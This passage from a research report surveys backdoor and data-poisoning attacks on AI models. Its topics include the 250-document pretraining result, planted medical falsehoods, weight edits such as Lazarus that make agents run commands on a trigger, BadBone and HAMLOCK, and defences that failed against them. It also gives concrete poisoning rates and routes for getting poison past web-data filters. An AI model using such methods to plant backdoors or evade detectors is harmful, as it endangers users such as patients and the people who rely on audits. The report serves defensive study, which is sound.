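2. If the attack succeeds, the finished model misbehaves on nearly all triggers, including new ones, and behaves normally on nearly all other inputs.
3. Anyone can then classify an input by checking whether the model misbehaves on it. The training run has therefore produced a working copy of the rule from labelled examples, which is exactly what it means to learn the rule.
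4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good copy.

For example, if half of all inputs are triggers, and the attacker's model misses 5% of them and misfires on 2% of the rest, the copy is wrong on 3.5% of inputs.

An attacker can therefore install a rule by poisoning only if an efficient algorithm can learn it from examples, and in that case the defender can reconstruct the rule with no more examples than the attacker used. Basing the rule on a secret key does not help the attacker. A defender with full access can read a key that is part of the model's input, and any other key can affect the weights only through the labels.

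Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Half of all possible lists were triggers, so guessing would be right half the time. An easy rule for identifying triggers depended on whether the number in one secret position was in the upper half of the range. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and used the remainder after division by 1,024.

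With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both were 48% to 51% accurate. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is not cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training cannot learn it.

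In another experiment, the trigger was the presence of every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. The attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to get the error down to 5%. The defender never needed more than the next sample size tested, which was roughly three times as large. Kaneko also tried three attacks from earlier research that were designed to evade particular detectors. The attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

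The defender in the proof already has correctly labelled examples of triggers, which is a very large advantage. To reconstruct the rule behind 250 poisoned scans, a hospital would need a comparable set of scans labelled by whether the attack affects them. A hospital with such a set would already know about the attack. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have some affected cases and want to find the others.

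Kaneko partly tests whether defenders could find their own examples with an existing program that searches a model for likely triggers. When the trigger was a set of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correctly labeled ones. Sets of three to eight strings required about three times as many, and with sets of ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. This suggests that for complicated triggers, finding the examples may be harder than learning from them.

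The theorem also does not apply if the attacker edits the weights directly, tampers with the random numbers used in training, designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key, or has the model consult an outside service. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these methods.

### Why the results are compatible

The results on undetectable backdoors are consistent with the proof that a defender can always reconstruct the rule, because the two concern different attackers and different tasks. All the impossibility results in the table apply to efficient defenders and depend on cryptographic assumptions.

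| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the defender tries to do | Can they do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Direct change to the model | Detect it by queries alone | No |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | Random numbers used in training | Detect it with full access | No |
| Draguns and colleagues | Direct change to the weights | Find an input that sets it off, with full access | No |
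| Christiano and colleagues | Attacker chooses the whole model | Recognise a randomly chosen trigger in use | Yes for learnable classes, no for programs in general |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Any route | Remove it without detecting it | Yes, if the truth is simple and the inputs are uniform |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | Reconstruct the rule from labelled examples | Yes, whenever the attack works |

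The two backdoors from 2022 show that detecting a backdoor and triggering it can be separate problems. A defender with the weights can detect the signature backdoor but cannot produce an input that triggers it. The random-feature backdoor is undetectable even with the weights, but anyone who sees a single input before and after the attacker's change can subtract one version from the other and recover the key.

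A defender can remove a backdoor's effects without detecting the backdoor. If the true answers are close to linear and the inputs are uniform, the defender can get safe answers from a model with an undetectable backdoor and never learn that it had one. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has the triggers, so it does not imply that anyone will detect a poisoned model.

For a hospital, the most important distinction is between a dishonest supplier and an outsider who can only mislabel training data. The supplier controls the weights and the random numbers, so it could in principle use cryptography to hide a backdoor, although nobody has proved this for the kinds of model that hospitals mostly use. The outsider cannot get that cryptographic protection. Their backdoor may still be hard to find in practice, but how hard has to be measured in experiments with real scanners.

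## Experiments that poison the training data

Most measurements of how much data an attacker has to poison come from language models. Developers train these models in two main stages, and an attacker can poison either one. Pretraining teaches the model to predict ordinary text, mostly from the public web, in units called tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model how to behave, such as by answering questions and refusing dangerous requests.

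### The same 250 documents at every size

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger model, because larger models train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

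The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

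The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To measure its effect, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of each model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

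The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.007% of the smallest training set and 0.00016% of the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was 43 times smaller. Earlier experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training data. At that rate, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

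To see whether this held for a different behaviour, they took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the public Pythia family and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up from 0.1% to 5% of the added data, but success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when they came bunched together, perhaps because a model learns from a whole batch in one step and needs a certain number of steps to pick up the behaviour. One of the poisoned Pythia models scored within a percentage point of the original on the standard benchmarks they used.

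Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is a very simple behaviour to teach a model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more examples. Kaneko's theorem implies that mislabelled data can install a trigger rule only if the model can learn that rule from examples during training. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats their result as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex rule for stealing data.

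The experiments also did not show that such a backdoor would survive a developer's later training. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the rate below 30%. But this training directly targeted the unwanted behaviour, and a developer who did not know what the backdoor did might not include the right examples.

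### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes fewer examples. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests it would normally refuse, but only after a trigger. Again, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. According to a formula they fitted to the results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases as the dataset grows. They warn that other formulas might fit as well.

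However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. In one series of tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate raised the number from 20 to 90. The order of the data matters too. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

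Attacks that poison fine-tuning data also work on medical tasks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used real patient data and found that both open and proprietary models were vulnerable when giving advice on prevention, diagnosis and treatment.

In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, had poisoned a coding model as a demonstration. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download its weights and change them. After ten poisoned examples, it reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

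The result is plausible, since 20 examples were enough in one of Souly and colleagues' tests, but it is weak evidence by itself. The Digital Trends article gives no success rate, number of trials or results on other coding tasks. Paxton-Fear also controlled the whole fine-tuning run. An attacker with that control could use 10,000 examples almost as easily as ten, so the small number matters less than it would to someone slipping examples into another company's data.

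For such an attacker, the harder part is getting people to use the altered model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to an article from Paxton-Fear's employer, points out that a hostile fine-tune has a different cryptographic hash from the original release, so checking the hash protects anyone who wants the original. It doesn't protect people who deliberately download a modified version, perhaps because it is better at some task.

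There are better measurements of similar attacks. Models in *Poison with Style*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, wrote code that failed to check its inputs properly in 95% of cases when the trigger was present, yet their scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 5%. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a company demonstration on five open-weight models with different designs. A security flaw in otherwise useful code is much subtler than gibberish, and a programmer could easily accept it.

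### Medical falsehoods in The Pile

An attacker can make a medical chatbot mislead everyone, without a trigger, by planting false claims in its training data for it to repeat. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), using The Pile, a popular public collection of training text.

The researchers picked 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that these topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. Most of the medical material comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of research, which outsiders cannot easily alter, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone might have written.

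According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. The articles averaged 600 tokens and imitated real research. NYU Langone, the health system where the study's senior author works, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

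Alber and colleagues trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 31.4 billion tokens. The false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, and lowered the share of poison in steps to 0.001%. To judge the harm, people read hundreds of passages that the clean and poisoned models had written about symptoms, risks, treatments and similar subjects.

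The poisoned models wrote more harmful passages on the targeted topics and on medical topics that the attack had not targeted. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.001% was the smallest share of poisoned training data that significantly increased harmful answers. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that level. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers, which is a better measure of the poison's effect because small models make medical mistakes even without poisoning.

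For that model, 0.001% is about 1.05 million tokens, or about 1,750 articles, which would cost less than $4 at the price above. Alber and colleagues estimate that poisoning the same share of the training data for Meta's LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. These prices cover writing the articles, not getting them into a model's training data.

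The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including questions from medical licensing exams. There are several likely reasons. The benchmarks contain few questions about any one poisoned topic. They are also mostly multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right option but still write something false when it answers freely. And models this small tend to do badly on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

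Alber and colleagues tried to repair poisoned models by instructing them to follow the best medical evidence, by giving them relevant research abstracts, and by fine-tuning one of them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced harmful answers. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the second test used only nine different abstracts, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

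### Checking the answers against a knowledge graph

The team had more success with a program that checks answers after a model writes them. The program uses a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two medical concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. This graph contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships, which its makers extracted from published research by computer. GPT-4 breaks the model's answer into statements of the same form, and the program looks for each one in the graph. It allows for synonyms, such as "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma", and flags statements it cannot find.

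According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, so about one flag in five was a false alarm.

That makes the check sound more practical than it is, because most of the passages in the test were harmful. The supplement also gives its overall accuracy, 78.1%, and together the three figures imply the following results for every 1,000 passages:

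| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 656 | 58 | 714 |
| Harmless | 161 | 125 | 286 |

The check wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless passages. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were harmful, 1,000 answers would produce about 46 correct alarms and 535 false ones, far too many for doctors to review. The check can also wrongly flag new discoveries, since a true statement missing from the graph looks the same as a false one.

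It doesn't require knowing whether anyone tampered with the model, and it can catch a chatbot's ordinary mistakes as well as planted ones.

### A fixed number or a percentage?

Souly and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, while Alber and colleagues give their results as percentages. The two findings are compatible. Doubling the percentage in a training set of fixed size also doubles the number, so Alber and colleagues' experiments could not show which one matters. The amounts are not very different either, since the smallest successful medical attack used about 1.05 million tokens, two and a half times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained.

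The two studies also measure different effects. If a trigger phrase never appears in the clean data, everything the model learns about it comes from the poison, however much other text there is. False claims about a well-known drug are mixed with true ones, which can counteract them. Suppose a training set has 1,000 accurate documents about the drug's safety and an attacker adds 250 false ones. A fifth of the documents on the subject are then false. If the training set is 100 times larger and has 100,000 accurate documents on the subject, the same 250 make up only 0.25%. The effect of such claims probably depends on the percentage of documents on the same subject that are false, so it should be easier to mislead a model about an obscure drug than about aspirin.

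In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions in models without using a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They tested how often each model preferred the favoured company. Models trained without the planted praise did so a little over half the time.

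Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate how many of its training tokens were poisoned. The two models in each pair of rows below trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, but the percentage of poisoned tokens was ten times higher for one than for the other.

| Model size (parameters) | Poison as a share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
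| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |

In the first two pairs, similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects despite the difference in percentage, but in the last pair the more diluted poison had less effect. The number of poisoned tokens thus seems to matter a good deal for opinions too. But larger models may learn more from each example, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. Ordinary web text also probably contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so the result might be different for a medical question whose correct answer appears in thousands of documents.

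Percentages make more sense when the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the amount of poison as a share of the training data and measures how well the resulting models predict clean text.

The figure of 250 may not apply to medical scans either. The hypothetical attack described earlier used about 250 altered images to make a model miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Unless those patients' scans share some feature that works as a trigger, correctly labelled scans from the same groups will counteract the altered ones. The attacker might then need more altered images as the number of correct ones grows.

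### Getting past collection and filtering

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get it there, which can sometimes be done cheaply. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who takes over a lapsed address controls what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites research that found an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, for about $60. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

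Developers filter web text heavily before they train on it. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would survive if an attacker posted it in the comments on ordinary web pages. They simulated this on archived copies, without touching live sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The text then went through three filters, which check for basic signs of bad text, for English and for overall quality. They passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% altogether. The chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data is therefore:

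0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think an attacker could reach that many by automating the comments.

This estimate is rough because it uses the filters from one public dataset, Dolma 3, and the leading AI companies may use others. It also leaves out spam filtering and moderation, which would presumably stop many of the comments. On the other hand, most of the pages in the count have no comments, and an attacker could skip those.

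Graf and colleagues also found that online adverts do not work as a route for poison, because their text usually loads separately and does not appear in the copies of pages that crawlers save. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. This removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the false claims that Graf and colleagues tested survived. The clearest evidence that a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model therefore comes from a kind of poison that rewriting can remove.

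The planted opinions also faded when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean examples. With 0.1% poison, the increase in preference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. When the poison looked like ordinary prose instead of a labelled conversation, the effect in the largest model disappeared. If the trend continues, opinions planted in web text would have little effect on the much larger models people use. But Souly and colleagues cite research that found larger models were more likely to keep backdoors, although the researchers installed those backdoors after pretraining.

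Fine-tuning data is a smaller target and harder to reach, because developers do not simply collect it from the web. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but say researchers have studied this possibility less.

Misleading a medical chatbot may also be easier without touching its training. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the chatbot will read. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says such instructions are often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools already in use. False information in the documents can also mislead a chatbot. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five malicious documents for each question.

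## Experiments that alter a finished model or the chip it runs on

An attacker who alters a finished model doesn't need to influence its training data, so the filters and moderators that stop most planted web text don't stop this attack. The attacker can also test the altered model before anyone uses it. The hard part is getting access to the file that stores the weights, supplying the model, or controlling the chip that runs it.

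### Writing false facts into a medical model

The simplest of these attacks needs no trigger and makes a model give the same false information to everyone who asks. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues did this to four open language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Meditron, a medical model.

Some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. When the text mentions insulin, such a layer adds what the model has learned about insulin. The researchers calculated an edit to one layer so that the model would describe insulin as a treatment for low blood sugar instead of high blood sugar. The edit changed about 1.1% of the weights and required no false documents.

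They tried this with 1,025 false medical statements. On average, the edited models became less likely to complete a sentence correctly and much more likely to complete it with the false claim, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. The claims also carried over to new contexts. After one edit, GPT-J's answers to several questions confidently described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

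Han and colleagues call these edits hard to detect because the models predicted ordinary text as well as before. That is a weak test, since one false claim about one drug would hardly affect those predictions. In another experiment, they inserted false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and Llama 3 changed its answers to 36% of the questions. A test that covers the altered fact therefore has a fair chance of exposing the edit, but testers would have to think to include that fact. The same method can also undo safety training. It raised the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 3 from 2% to 58% on a standard benchmark.

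Later researchers have looked for ways to find and undo such edits. *Position* (2025), a paper on the risks of model editing, reports that they had at first reversed only false facts that an attacker supplies in the prompt, not ones in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues then used only the altered weights, with no information about the edits. They identified the inserted answer with up to 99% accuracy and reversed up to 94% of the edits. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also reports accurate detection, but concludes that detectors generalise poorly and that edits to the weights are hard to undo without the original model.

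### Lazarus: a few neurons and a trigger

An edit that takes effect only after a trigger is much harder to find by asking the model questions. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed how small such an edit can be. Their paper, *Lazare, veni foras*, describes Lazarus, an attack on AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and change files on a user's computer.

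Many neurons in a language model are dormant, which means removing them barely changes what the model writes. Lazarus changes fewer than ten of them, all near the model's output. The edited neurons stay almost inactive on ordinary text but respond strongly to a trigger, which can be as mundane as a date or an error message. Each one then forces the model to write one token, and together they produce a short command. An agent that runs this command can download and run a longer program, so even a small edit can do as much damage as the agent's permissions allow.

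In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 examples. The altered model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of the test cases with the trigger. The command was harmless and only printed a message. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to alter, with a success rate of 51% using 23 examples and 84% using about 2,400.

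In more than 2,000 test cases without the trigger, Nemotron never predicted the command. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 700, so a heavily used agent might produce the command without the trigger and reveal the tampering.

The two altered versions of Qwen also did nearly as well as the original on ordinary tests. The original solved 62% of one set of competition mathematics problems, and the altered versions solved 58% and 60%. The original completed 41 of 88 computer tasks, and each altered version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

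These success rates overstate how well the attack would work in practice. Zeng and colleagues mostly measured whether the model predicted each token of the command in a recorded session, with the earlier tokens already filled in. A real agent has to produce the whole command by itself, in the format its software requires. When the researchers made a single edit to Qwen for use with several agent programs, the success rate ranged from 26% to 75%. It was 40% for a program whose format was not in the training examples.

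TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which an altered Nemotron agent worked normally on a server for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script.

Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Attackers would need a way to change the stored weights, such as a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, thinks Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He objects that Microsoft's article recommends using AI agents to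 audit models but gives no detection rates, and that an attacker could design an edit to evade the scanner.

In the research paper, Zeng and colleagues asked two AI models to inspect 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones, without access to the originals. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the altered models but gave no verdict on nearly all the unaltered ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the altered models and wrongly cleared 41%. A simpler program that checks for neurons with unusual weights caught 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unaltered ones. This result doesn't answer Kirkwood's second objection, because all the altered models were versions of three originals and none was designed to evade the program.

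Lazarus also weakens Banerjee and Aarne's argument that tampering is too difficult and unprofitable to attract ordinary criminals. The coding agent Claude Code discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026, and an agent with access to passwords or payment systems could be worth a good deal to a thief.

### Backdoors that wait for the customer

Many organisations download a general-purpose model and adapt it to their own task, which can destroy a backdoor in the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports an experiment in which a model trained on German traffic signs was adapted to Belgian ones. A backdoor written directly into the weights disappeared after one pass through the new training data.

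Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, designed a backdoor that works only after the customer adapts the model. It targets visual prompt learning, a method that takes little computing and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The customer instead learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, to add to every image. The pattern lets the model's existing categories stand for new ones, so a model trained on everyday objects could, for example, sort satellite images.

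The altered model misclassifies an image only if both the attacker's trigger and the pattern the customer learned to adapt the model are present. The attacker can't know exactly what that pattern will be, so they imitate the adaptation on similar images while training the backdoor. On three image collections, the trigger made an adapted ResNet50 model assign images to the attacker's category 97% to 99% of the time.

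Passing a security check at download shows very little about the model the customer will eventually use. The customer has not yet learned the pattern, so even a tester who knew the trigger would find nothing wrong. When Yang and colleagues tried the trigger on unadapted models, it produced the attacker's category 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model.

The researchers also tested six published defences. They ran the first four in the table on six altered models (two each of ResNet18, ResNet50 and a third design called BiT) and the last two on a single ResNet18.

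| Defence | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs possible triggers and looks for an unusual one | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons to find ones that a trigger might control | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Trains 50 classifiers to recognise backdoored models | 98% to 100% of the classifiers flagged the BiT models, but only 2% to 40% flagged the ResNet models |
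| NAD | Retrains the model on clean images | Left the backdoor working, with 99% success in one ResNet50 |
| CLP | Removes suspicious parts of the network | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy on the customer's task fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Tries to make the model unlearn the backdoor | Left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 14% |

Yang and colleagues think most of the defences failed because the backdoor was dormant. That can't be the full explanation, because they ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on models they had already adapted, in which the trigger alone could activate the backdoor. Two of the three detectors still missed it every time. Customers should test a model again after adapting it, but a second scan with the same tools may not help.

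CLP did better than the researchers' summary suggests. They count it as a failure because it left the model with only 52% accuracy, but a clean ResNet18 reaches just 54% after the same adaptation. CLP mostly removed the extra accuracy the model had gained from the attacker's training.

An ordinary accuracy test might also have raised suspicion. On the original task of sorting images into 1,000 categories, the altered ResNet50 scored 72%, compared with 76% for the clean version. With 50,000 test images, that gap is too large to be chance. But on a customer's task, the altered model scored 91% and the clean one 52%, again because the attacker had trained the altered model on similar images. A customer who cared only about that task would have preferred the altered model.

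The attack also depends on the customer following the supplier's instructions for matching old categories to new ones, and on the attacker roughly knowing the task. When the researchers prepared a model with photographs of faces and adapted it to everyday objects, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but accuracy on normal images was 11.5%, barely better than guessing. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports no known case in a deployed system.

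Other attacks take effect only after the customer fine-tunes the model. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes language models that do well on safety evaluations but misbehave after fine-tuning on almost any dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists inserting adverts and refusing harmless requests among the planted behaviours, and reports that the attack is much less successful if the customer's training data conflicts with the planted behaviour. These behaviours need no further trigger, so repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning should reveal them if the tests look for them. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the same idea to image models but adds a trigger, which makes retesting less useful.

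### Half in the model, half in the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The researchers changed up to three neurons in image models so that the neurons' values became unusually high when a trigger was present. This change alone had almost no effect on the models' answers. But a small circuit on the chip detects the high values, and another circuit then changes the model's output to the attacker's choice.

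On four image collections, when the model ran with the malicious circuits, the attack succeeded every time with one altered neuron and 93% to 100% of the time with three. Without the circuits, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in at most 0.6% of cases. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than 3 percentage points.

Inspecting the model alone reveals little because it still classifies images with the trigger correctly. The detection methods Neural Cleanse and MNTD never flagged it. Two other methods, which examine the model's internal activity or how stable its answers are, did no better than guessing, though they caught 81% to 100% of the images containing a similar trigger planted with an ordinary backdoor. Retraining didn't remove the single-neuron version either, because the model had no wrong answers to correct.

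The researchers also tested the model and circuits together with two detection methods that need only inputs and outputs. Both did little better than chance at finding HAMLOCK, but they mostly missed the ordinary backdoor too, so this is weak evidence that HAMLOCK is especially hard to find.

There is less evidence on the hardware side. Chip-design software estimated that the circuits would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area, and would increase power use by 3.4% in one design and at most 1.1% in the other cases. Amgain and colleagues argue that normal variation between chips would hide these changes, but they did not run any hardware tests. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that defenders could inspect finished chips for malicious circuits and monitor the model while it runs (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*).

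HAMLOCK requires more access than the other attacks, because the attacker has to alter the weights and also control the design or manufacture of the chip. A dishonest manufacturer could do both if a customer sent it a model to install. Even a customer who trained the model and kept a clean copy would struggle to check that the installed weights match it, because reading them back from the finished device is usually impractical. But the attack applies only to custom chips, like those in some cars and portable devices, so it wouldn't work against a hospital that runs its scan-reading model on an ordinary server with general-purpose processors.

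### Comparison of the four attacks

The last column includes checks that the researchers did not run but that should work given how the attack operates.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect on normal accuracy | Checks passed | Checks that would have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical fact editing | Stored weights | No change in predicting ordinary text | General language test | Questions about the altered fact; comparison with the original weights |
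| Lazarus | Stored weights, before deployment | 0 to 5 percentage points lower | Mathematics and computer-task benchmarks | Comparison with the original weights; a scan for unusual neurons, in most cases |
| BadBone | Supply of the base model, and a rough idea of the customer's task | About 4 points lower on the original task, but higher on the customer's | Trigger test before adaptation; Neural Cleanse; ABS | Comparison with a clean model's weights or accuracy; MNTD for one of three designs |
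| HAMLOCK | Weights, and the chip's design or manufacture | Less than 3 points lower | Neural Cleanse; MNTD; tests of inputs and outputs on the full system | None that the researchers ran; possibly inspection of the chip |

Attackers can sometimes get a model's weights without breaking in. Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model still did well on standard benchmarks. Altering a model that a hospital already uses is harder, because the attacker needs an insider or must break into the hospital's or its supplier's systems.

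## Recorded cases of sabotage and intrusion

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in laboratories, on models that the researchers controlled. Public records of real attacks are much sparser, and many rely on one side's account. The most detailed record concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. According to Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, the company said Tian disliked how his team allocated its resources and had written and altered code to disrupt research. Tian admits that he interfered with a colleague's training runs, but he and ByteDance disagree about how he did it, for how long and how many people it affected.

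### What Tian's former colleagues allege

On 12 October 2026, Tian gave his version of events on a podcast. Former colleagues responded the same day with a long technical report alleging that he sabotaged two projects between March and July 2024. Three of them signed it. Two of the three are joint first authors on one of the projects, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), so they were in a position to know. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) has the fullest summary and warns that the report gives only one side. The details below are the colleagues' allegations, mostly as Huxiu reports them.

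The first project, LlamaGen, was a small experiment in generating images from text. It used fewer than 100 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The team had used an existing language model to turn text into lists of numbers that captured the text's meaning, and saved these lists on a shared server. Tian's code allegedly mixed random noise into the lists, then rescaled them to their original overall size.

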